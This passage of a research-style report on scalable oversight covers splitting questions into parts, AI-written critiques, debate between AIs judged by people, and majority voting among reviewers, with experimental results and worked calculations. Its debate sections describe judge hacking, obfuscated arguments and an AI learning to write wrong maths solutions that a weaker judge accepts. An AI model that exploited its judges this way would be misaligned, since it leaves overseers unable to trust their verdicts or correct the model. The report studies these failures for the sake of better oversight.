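| One person who is right 99% of the time | 99% | 82% |
| Majority of three people, each right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes | 99.3% | 86% |
| The same, but on 2% of subquestions all three make the same mistake | 97.7% | 63% |

A check can also stop mistakes from spreading. In the route-finding task, the program gets two suggestions for the next step and tests whether each is connected to the starting point. If both are, it picks the one that seems closer to the destination.

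The 36% can make splitting look worse than it is. Suppose the 20 subquestions ask whether each step of an AI's argument is sound, and the team accepts the argument only if every step passes. If one person checks each step with 95% accuracy, the team accepts 36% of sound arguments and about 2% of arguments that contain one bad step. Most of its mistakes are false alarms, which it can reduce by having someone else recheck the rejected steps.

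When the answers are numbers that will be added together, mistakes may even cancel out. If a total cost consists of 20 equal items, and each estimate is typically off by 20% in either direction, the total is typically off by only about 4.5%. But if every estimate is 20% too low, the total will also be 20% too low.

Software can combine the answers to the parts when the rules for combining them are exact. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a system that checks what an AI agent has done by splitting the check into small yes-or-no questions, each answerable from the record of the agent's actions. A simple program answers the questions it can, a language model judges the rest, and a formal verification tool works out what the answers imply. This prevents errors of logic, but a wrong answer can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

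Another way to divide the work is by expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer, although experts can still rule out options in their own fields. In a simple version, each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the AI chose the ruled-out option on 10% of the questions, it probably chose a wrong one on about 30%, so its accuracy is about 70%. This method estimates how often the AI is wrong without anyone needing to know the right answers. It catches only some individual mistakes, and it fails if the experts rule out correct options.

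### What happened when people answered the parts

In two recent experiments, an AI split questions into parts and people helped with them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest. The AI proposed an answer to each subquestion, asked people for their own answer when it was unsure, and combined everything into a final answer.

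Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that need a web search, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very difficult academic questions, but it did not rise on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. Each result comes from only about 15 to 30 questions, so the size of the gains is uncertain. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI split the deception questions into questions about what a conversation was about, and left out whether the speaker was deceiving anyone. This explanation is plausible, because people can answer every part correctly and still get the whole wrong if the parts leave out the question that matters.

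A larger experiment, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. It used 3,957 questions, some of which asked whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Three people's verdicts were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with an AI that split the task. But on questions that the same AI model got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with this help. They also recognised fewer of the detailed dangerous plans (84.9%, down from 89.7%).

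This drop may be due more to showing people an AI's answers than to splitting tasks. In one set of questions, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subquestions, so people were mostly reviewing its work. The drop resembles what Jain and colleagues found when fact-checkers saw an AI's verdict. The researchers also did not assign the forms of help in a way that could establish cause and effect. A fairer test of decomposition would have people answer the subquestions without first seeing the AI's answers.

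### Recursive reward modelling

In *recursive reward modelling*, developers first train an AI on simple tasks that people can judge unaided. That AI then helps people judge a more capable AI's work on harder tasks, and the more capable AI can later help them judge the work of the next AI.

Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so other AIs summarise the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop. People can train each helper separately because a plot summary is easier to judge than a whole novel.

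People therefore judge the helpers' work first, then judge the novel with the helpers' assistance. The simpler questions are meant to make their judgments more accurate, so a reader whose judgment wouldn't improve with a second week on the manuscript may still be able to judge the novel well. The method fails if people have to read the whole novel anyway to judge the summary properly.

Leike and colleagues also say the helpers must cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, training could produce novels with good spelling and lively characters but nonsensical endings. They suggest having one AI propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the first left out.

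These proposals leave open whether mistakes accumulate. A helper that overlooks a certain kind of flaw could lead people to reward an AI that produces such flaws, and that AI might become the next helper. Several independent helpers might correct one another, but if they all overlook the same kind of flaw, adding more like them won't reveal it.

### Critiques written by an AI

An AI can also point out possible flaws in another AI's answer and leave a person to decide which are real. The assumption, stated in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), is that the help is easier to judge than the original answer. For example, checking a reported bug is usually easier than finding it. The person no longer has to search for flaws, but must still be able to recognise one when the AI points it out.

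In one experiment, people looked for flaws in summaries of articles and stories, with or without eight AI-written criticisms. People with the criticisms reported about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. In summaries written to mislead, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without the criticisms.

The share of their criticisms that were valid was about the same with help (71%) as without it (73%). Because people reported more flaws with help, they also raised more false alarms, roughly 0.4 per misleading summary instead of 0.2. But if they had only become less careful about what they reported, we would expect the valid share to fall more than it did. This suggests that the help revealed real flaws, although a proper measure of sensitivity would need summaries with no flaws.

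McAleese and colleagues tested a critic based on GPT-4 on answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who read the criticism agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. In a separate check, second reviewers who saw no criticisms gave similarly bad ratings to 6% of answers previously rated flawless. The difference exaggerates how much the criticisms improved people's judgment, because the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had picked out as suspicious. Some people may also have accepted false criticisms.

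The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. This is encouraging because it means people could reject at least some false criticisms. The code was short, though, and a bug spread across several files may be hard to confirm even after someone has described it.

Critiques can still be useful when more effort doesn't help people find flaws. But if people can't tell real flaws from imaginary ones, critiques may only make them more suspicious or persuade them of things that aren't true. A critic may also fail to mention a flaw. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognise some bad answers without being able to explain what was wrong with them.

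Using several AI critics has limited benefit because they repeat each other more often than human critics do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. However, 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct.

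### Tasks whose parts still need judgment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute challenge these proposals most directly. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making AI safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

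Part of the danger comes from mistakes in individual studies. Researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm, so they rely on indirect tests and must interpret the results, which people often do badly. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted that light travelled through an "aether". Later experiments corrected them, but people who wrongly decide that an AI is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

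Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than a human researcher's. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no one would think to look for, such as naming a test's file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the AI being tested. It can produce more research than people can read carefully, and its arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow.

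Even if every study is sound, people may combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest an AI is not scheming but share one doubtful assumption about how AI systems behave. Suppose a team starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper would halve the odds if it were independent of the others. Ten papers would bring the probability down to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and the papers reveal nothing. The probability of scheming is then

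0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about 50 times higher. Ten more papers that make the same assumption would leave it at 5%, so the research itself has plateaued, however carefully people read each paper.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that structured discussions among experts, or better selection, training and interfaces for judges, would be enough. They offer no experiment for this, and it is too pessimistic for some tasks, since a six-month course brought radiographers close to the level of radiologists. But the radiographers practised on at least 500 cases, and there are few such cases with known answers on which people could practise judging whether an advanced AI is safe.

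They also doubt that splitting a task removes the need for difficult judgments. One part of a safety assessment might be to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed AI reveals about a much more capable one. Experts may disagree about this too. According to Bowkis and colleagues, amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate (covered in the next section) all assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. These methods also lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that may be wrong for the same reason.

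The same problem can arise in ordinary work. The team checking company reports could ask separately whether a figure has the right digits, year, category and accounting rule. Beck and colleagues' reviewers missed most errors involving the rules, and splitting the check would not make the question about rules easier. The team could, however, send that question to a specialist and leave the rest to other reviewers.

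Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition can still help if each part is easier for people to judge than the whole, but they regard how often this is true in AI safety research as an open question. How much easier the parts must be depends on how the answers combine. Suppose people can judge a whole question correctly 60% of the time, and splitting it produces 20 parts that must all be right. They would need to judge each part correctly about 97.5% of the time to match that 60%. Much lower accuracy could be enough if a few mistakes would not change the conclusion, or if other people can catch them.

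A team can test whether splitting questions into parts helps its reviewers by using questions that they find hard but specialists can answer reliably. The team would randomly assign some reviewers to judge whole questions and others to judge the parts, with the same total time for each question. It would then compare the final verdicts with the specialists' answers. Scoring the parts separately would show whether the remaining mistakes came from the answers to the subquestions or from how the team combined them.

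## Debate between AIs before a human judge

Debate is meant to narrow a dispute between two AIs to one small point that a person can settle, whereas splitting a question into 20 parts can leave people with 20 judgments to make.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
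3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

If this works, the AIs learn that honest answers win, and people can later use those answers without holding a debate each time.

One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI, Alice, says there are 80,000 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, but counting them by hand would take far too long. A second AI, Bob, disputes her answer, so Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until, after 20 splits, only one number is left and Alice is wrong about whether it is prime. The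 judge only has to do some addition and check that single number. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could not have won.

A debate about a company's total emissions could narrow in the same way to one figure on one page. It would follow only one of the many lines of argument open to the AIs, but the result can still be good evidence about the whole question if both AIs picked their strongest points. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go between two professionals. A beginner who doesn't understand the moves can still count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

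"AI safety via debate" also proves a mathematical result in which a fast computer program that never makes mistakes replaces the human judge. If a single AI presents an answer with supporting evidence, this judge can settle any question in the class NP, where correct answers have short proofs that are easy to check. If two AIs argue perfectly, it can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains all of NP as well as problems such as who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Because people make mistakes, the result only shows how much debate could help a perfectly reliable judge.

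### What has to be true of the judge

The central assumption, in the paper's words, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This means that when both AIs argue as well as they can, the one defending the truth must win more often. That requires the judge to be right often enough about the points on which debates end.

Debate does not assume that people judge better when they have more time. A judge whose accuracy stops rising after two minutes may be adequate, as long as that accuracy is high enough on the final points in dispute.

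For training, the judge's accuracy could be fairly modest, as it can with plain human feedback. Over thousands of debates, a judge who is right about 60% of the time on every kind of final point would still favour honesty.

The judge's average accuracy can be misleading, though, because the AIs influence where a debate ends. In an invented example, a judge is always right about 90% of possible final points and always wrong about the other 10%. A dishonest AI can choose among 20 lines of argument that lead to unrelated points. The chance that at least one of them ends where the judge is wrong is

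1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The honest AI might steer the debate elsewhere or explain the judge's mistake, but the 90% average does not show that it could.

Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to change her mind could become less biased, while one who welcomes anything that confirms her views could be misled further. They suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, but they stress that this is only an intuition and that the threshold might vary widely between questions.

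One proposal is to run experiments in which people play all three roles. Two experts argue, one for the truth and one for a falsehood, and a layperson decides. Researchers could find out whether some people are consistently better judges, whether training improves judgment, and whether skill in judging one subject carries over to another. In an informal trial on a computer science question, the layperson chose the lying expert because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert had not noticed and so never corrected. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

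### Where the judge's limits still matter

Some debates may depend on a question that argument cannot make easier for the judge. Suppose a dispute about fraud comes down to whether a witness lied in a recorded statement. If the judge were typical of those in Bond and DePaulo's lie-detection experiments, an AI defending a lying witness would win 53% of the time, so training on such cases would reward the wrong side slightly more often than the right one. The AIs would need to give the judge something to check, such as a document that contradicted the witness. A judge could have the same problem deciding whether a photograph looks genuine.

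A different problem arises when a debate ends on a question of taste, such as which of two wines is better, because no answer key can show whether the judge chose correctly. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding an AI that argues convincingly that a question can't be settled, since admitting ignorance does far less harm than lying successfully. Judges would have to give this reward sparingly, because an AI that could always win by claiming ignorance would be useless.

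Debaters may also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, a problem researchers call *judge hacking*. Systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, according to a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, as summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). For example, Beck and colleagues' reviewers accepted most of the errors that depended on reporting rules, so an AI trained to convince them could learn to use those rules to hide wrong answers.

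Irving has since written in online comments that systematic human bias can make the method fail however good the training is. He is particularly concerned about using such methods to judge AI-produced safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

Even a perfect judge may not be enough if an argument is too long for anyone to find its flaw. In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half was wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a harder case after experiments in which people debated mostly counterintuitive physics questions. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters with the wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents could not rebut simply. Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*.

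Suppose such an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither AI knows which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, but he has to guess which half contains the mistake each time the argument is split. He has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row and reaching the mistake. Otherwise the debate ends on a sound step, which the judge correctly approves, and the wrong answer wins.

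Researchers have tried to solve this by changing the rules of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed one set of rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that under those rules, an honest AI can beat any given lie, but its winning strategy may depend on the lie in complicated ways. The 2026 paper presents a protocol in which honesty is each AI's best strategy whatever its opponent does, and an AI can efficiently find a flawed part of any wrong claim. These are mathematical results, and a person must still recognise the flaw once an AI has found it. The two AIs also need similar abilities and knowledge because otherwise, as Irving notes, the stronger one could use arguments the weaker one cannot answer.

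### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for different answers to hard questions about a short story. The judges had limited time with the story and read one or two rounds of argument. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), reading the arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

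That paper, by Michael and colleagues, reports a more successful experiment with the same collection of questions. This time, the judges could not see the story at all, but they could question the debaters, who could quote from it, and decide when to end the debate. Debate improved the judges' accuracy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. The experiment differed from the earlier ones in several ways, so we can't tell which difference made debate work.

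Khan and colleagues then found that debate between AIs helped human judges, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Again, the debaters could read a story that the judges could not. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in every format tested, and both became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. This is encouraging for the use of debate to oversee more capable AIs.

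In these two experiments, however, the debaters supplied evidence that the judges had no other way to get. A page of well-chosen quotations might have helped just as much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate has less of an advantage when judges can see the passage themselves.

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical subjects such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and quantum computers. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and then gave up. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The researchers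 told participants not to look anything up.

Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI, which had been assigned either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the groups were small, and their different starting points make them harder to compare.

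The researchers had tried to balance people's prior beliefs by first asking everyone about a broader claim, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They wanted about half of each group to hold the false belief, so they randomly removed some responses from any side that was too large. The debate group ended up with 47 people who held the true belief and 45 who held the false one, but the consultancy group had 48 and 32. Balancing the broad belief also did not balance answers to the specific question, on which the debate group began below chance. If that group had guessed again at random, its score would have tended to rise toward 50%.

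Comparing only the final scores avoids the problem of the low starting point, but the result is very uncertain. The debate group finished 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +24 points.

Two more groups provide evidence, because their members each read a debate and answered alone before joining a group discussion. The table gives these individual answers.

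| What people did before answering again | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate (later discussed it with people) | 127 | 52% | 63% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate (later discussed it with AIs) | 105 | 50% | 54% | 18 | 14 |
| All who read a debate | 324 | 48% | 59% | 58 | 25 |
| Questioned one AI | 80 | 51% | 49% | 16 | 18 |

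Neither of the additional groups improved significantly on its own, but the three groups together gained about 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 16. This estimate is smaller than the first group's gain of 16 points but more reliable, because it is based on more people who started close to chance.

Debate also created less false confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 in the first debate group and from 57 to 73 in the consultancy group, which had become no more accurate. Oskamp also found that confidence rose without a gain in accuracy with case studies.

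The comparison put consultancy at a disadvantage, because the researchers made the AI defend a false statement in half of the sessions. Open consultancy would have been closer to ordinary use. When asked directly, five commercial AI models chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time. Someone who trusted their answers would therefore be right much more often than someone judging a debate, where accuracy was 59%. But debate is intended for cases where an AI might be wrong or misleading and nobody has an answer key to check it against.

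These results suggest that debate helps people somewhat on unfamiliar factual questions. Recchia and colleagues' one-round arguments also produced a small gain, which could have been due to chance. None of these experiments shows what would happen if an AI trained on thousands of debates before human judges and learned their weaknesses. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no such training, no outside experts checked the statements, and the questions did not require long chains of reasoning. Irving also thinks experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments.

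### Experiments with AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough to use in thousands of debates, so they have provided much of the evidence. The original 2018 paper included a simple test in which a program judged images of handwritten digits after seeing only six pixels of each. When the pixels were random, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it picked the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit in advance and could not fake a pixel.

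That test shows how much debaters can help by choosing what a judge sees. It also suggests judge hacking, since in most of the successful lies, the debater passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The program was prone to these mistakes because debaters could reveal ink but not blank paper.

Results with language models have been less consistent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weaker AIs as judges of stronger ones in 2024. According to Carro and colleagues, debate offered little benefit over asking the judge directly when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

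Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates the successes from the failures. In their version of debate, one AI solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. They compared this with open consultancy, which had no critic. The score in the last column gives equal weight to how well the judge assesses right solutions and wrong ones.

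| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain in judging score from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on instructions |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
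| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

A judge could benefit from debate without being good at solving the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but debate helped it greatly as a judge. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, a critic could point to a specific input on which a program failed, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise objections without checking them.

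Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough when the debaters are not being trained. But there were only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough.

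Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train an AI on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the AI learned to write wrong solutions that a weaker AI judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the AI was trained on the correct answers.

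The researchers also saw judge hacking in their early runs. Critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critics to 150 words prevented this, but it could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think judge hacking will probably happen unless someone restricts the debaters.

Part of the problem may be that AIs are rewarded for persuading the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two AIs can change their answers as they look for the source of their disagreement. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the method relies on the AIs being generally honest, so it offers less protection when they may be dishonest, which is when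 debate is most needed.

### Why AI judges may not stand in for people

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people and AIs responded differently to the same kind of debate. Among people who began with the false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. The two situations differ because an AI playing a part may stick to its instructions even after seeing good evidence against the belief.

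Without such instructions, AI judges were often right before any debate. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Weaker models were not good substitutes for people either. The accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48% after debate, whereas debate had helped people.

An AI judge's weaknesses can also differ from a person's. An AI judge's preference for long objections might not be shared by a busy human reviewer, and a debater trained against an AI judge could fail to discover the misunderstandings and loyalties that sway people. A team that plans to use human judges needs to test debate on people like its own reviewers, and to repeat the test as the debaters improve.

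### New information or judgment people already had?

Debate might raise a plateau in human judgment by giving people information they lacked, or it might work only where they could already tell right from wrong once shown where to look. There is some evidence for each. In the experiments with hidden stories, the debaters clearly supplied new information. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the AI judges could already see everything relevant, so the critic helped mainly by pointing them to a flaw they could check.

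Carro and colleagues' participants fall in between. They received new facts but could not verify them, and 41% of their answers were still wrong. Some could apparently tell which account was more coherent, but not reliably. Their results are probably a better guide to debates that end in claims the judge cannot check.

A simple model shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose that 60% of debates end on a point that the judge can check with 90% accuracy, and on the rest the judge can only guess. Overall accuracy is then

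0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

Giving the judge more time might raise accuracy on checkable points from 90% to 95%, which would bring overall accuracy to 77%. Getting 80% of debates to end on checkable points would instead bring it to 82%. With these invented numbers, better evidence and clearer debates would improve accuracy more than extra judging time. The calculation would be too optimistic if the AIs had learned to steer debates toward points on which the judge does worse than guessing.

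An experiment could separate the effects of information and argument by randomly assigning people to answer alone, to see only the evidence that the AIs cite, or to read the full debate. If people who saw only the evidence did as well as those who read the debate, a good search tool might replace the debate. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% would take about 380 independent judgments per group, roughly four times as many as in Carro and colleagues' main debate group. The researchers should also record which point each debate ended on, because the dishonest side might usually win on some type of point even if average accuracy were 60%.

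## When more judges help and when they do not

In a debate, one person usually decides the verdict. A team with more hours available could give that person more time or ask several people to judge the same case. Asking several people works better if they tend to make different mistakes.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose five reviewers each have a 60% chance of judging any given answer correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

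10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

If each reviewer were right only 45% of the time, the same vote would be right 41% of the time, because voting amplifies the reviewers' existing tendency to be right or wrong.

A majority vote can therefore make a team more accurate than any single reviewer could be, however long she worked. In the invented effort curve near the start of this report, a reviewer was right 56.3% of the time after 5 minutes and could never exceed 60%. With 25 minutes, she would be right 59.9% of the time. If five such reviewers spent 5 minutes each, for the same total time, their majority would be right 61.7% of the time.

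According to *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, a majority vote is likely to help when average accuracy is above 50% and people make different mistakes. An average above 50% is not enough by itself. In the middle column below, reviewers are right 80% of the time on half of the cases and 40% of the time on the other half, which averages to 60%.

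| Judges voting | 60% on every case | 80% on half, 40% on half | 45% on every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% | 43% |
| 5 | 68% | 63% | 41% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% | 37% |
| 21 | 83% | 59% | 32% |

With enough judges, the middle column would fall to 50%, because the majority would be right on every easier case and wrong on every misleading one.

### Mistakes that judges share

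When judges give scores or estimates, a team can average them. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's errors, a measure of how widely they spread, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The variance of the error in an average of *n* judges is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With σ² = 1, more judges reduce the variance as follows:

| Judges | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.3) |
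|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

When the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.3, five judges are worth about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 3.3. Averaging reduces the random errors that differ between judges but leaves the error they share. It can therefore help when wine judges are inconsistent, but it does little when ten research papers rest on the same doubtful assumption.

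### Two readers for each mammogram

A team of reviewers looking for faults can act on anything that any of them finds, so they do not have to vote. Some breast-screening programmes work this way. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. Two radiologists read each examination without knowing the other's opinion, and the programme recalled every woman whom either flagged.

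| | First reader | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%, and the pair was better than one reader at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The increase alone doesn't show this, because a single reader could also find more cancers by recalling more women. Including cancers that appeared before the next screening, the first reader found 71% of all cancers and the pair found 81%. Taking false alarms into account, d′ was about 2.5 for one reader and 2.8 for two. At a d′ of 2.5, one reader would have needed roughly 4,600 false alarms to find as many cancers as the pair did with 2,842.

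The readers still missed many of the same cancers. If each had missed 29% of cancers independently, together they would have found 92%. Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible to anyone at the time of screening.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the number of cancers suggests. The invasive cancers that only the second reader found were more often low-grade (59% against 40%), and some might never have caused harm. Coolen and colleagues also note that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody else would check.

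Other programmes have the two readers discuss their disagreements or ask a third person to decide. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites evidence that double reading leads to fewer recalls than single reading when it includes such a step, but more when it doesn't. An analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms from the English trial of reading order, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (2018), found that a second reader increased cancer detection and reduced recalls.

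Discussing disagreements can spare many women a recall. In *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Robinson and Johnston describe 815 disagreements that one screening unit discussed over two years. The unit recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers. Recalling all 815 would have meant another 503 recalls.

But discussion can lead judges to dismiss a correct finding. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a study of eight radiologists, a second reading followed by discussion raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%, but the readers also dismissed one cancer that the first reader had noticed. Two breast specialists among the eight found 25 of the 37 additional cancers, so the benefit depended heavily on who the second reader was.

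### How many people should look for defects

*More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) compared several hurried software testers with one unhurried tester. In one year, 79 students had two hours to test part of a text editor that contained planted defects. The next year, 51 students tested the same part for as long as they liked, an average of 9.9 hours. Everyone worked alone, and the researchers then pooled the reports of randomly chosen testers.

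| Testers | Total hours | Different defects found | Valid share of reports, duplicates merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with no time limit | 9.9 | 11.3 | 73% |
| 1 with two hours | 2 | 7.6 | 82% |
| 2 with two hours each | 4 | 12.1 | 78% |
| 5 with two hours each | 10 | 19.3 | 69% |
| 10 with two hours each | 20 | 25.8 | 60% |

In about the same total time, five hurried testers found 71% more defects than one unhurried tester. But the two groups came from different years, and the deadline may have made people work faster. In an earlier study by Biffl and Halling, which had no deadline, dividing the time among several people made little difference. Three people together found 22.5% of the defects in a requirements document in their first two hours, while one person found 21% in six hours.

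The evidence for adding a second person is more consistent. Mäntylä and Itkonen collected 13 sets of results from software testing, document review and usability checks. On average, the second person raised the number of defects found by about 50%, with a range of 25% to 78%. None of the 13 was a code review, but at Lucent two code reviewers also found more defects than one reviewer did.

Four reviewers at Lucent found no more than two did, whereas every added tester here found something new. Lucent's review meetings may explain the difference, since the testers had no meeting where their findings could be rejected.

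More people also produce more false and duplicate reports. Mäntylä and Itkonen looked for the number of testers that best balanced the share of defects found against the share of reports that were valid, weighting the two equally. It was 7 to 22 if merging duplicates took no effort, and 3 to 7 if a duplicate was as bad as a false report. For code review, two people are a sensible starting point, and a team that can merge findings easily has more reason to try a third or fourth.

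### Lies, news and deepfakes

Judgments about whether someone is lying are harder to pool, because a judge usually can't point to the lie as a tester can point to a defect. Suppose five independent judges have the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found. A majority vote would raise the share of truths recognised from 61% to 70% but lower the share of lies recognised from 47% to 44%. The panel would tell lies from truths better than one judge would (a d′ of 0.38 instead of 0.20), but it would catch fewer lies because voting also strengthens the judges' tendency to answer "true".

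The team could correct for this by flagging every statement that at least two of the five call a lie. That would catch 77% of the lies but also flag 65% of the truths. Both calculations are probably optimistic, since some honest people look dishonest to everybody.

Working as a group may improve judgment in a way that taking a vote does not. In experiments that Klein and Epley reported in 2015, groups were better than individuals at recognising lies and no different at recognising truths. *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* also reports that groups can detect deception better than individuals, especially if their members have worked together before, but that larger groups do no better than smaller ones.

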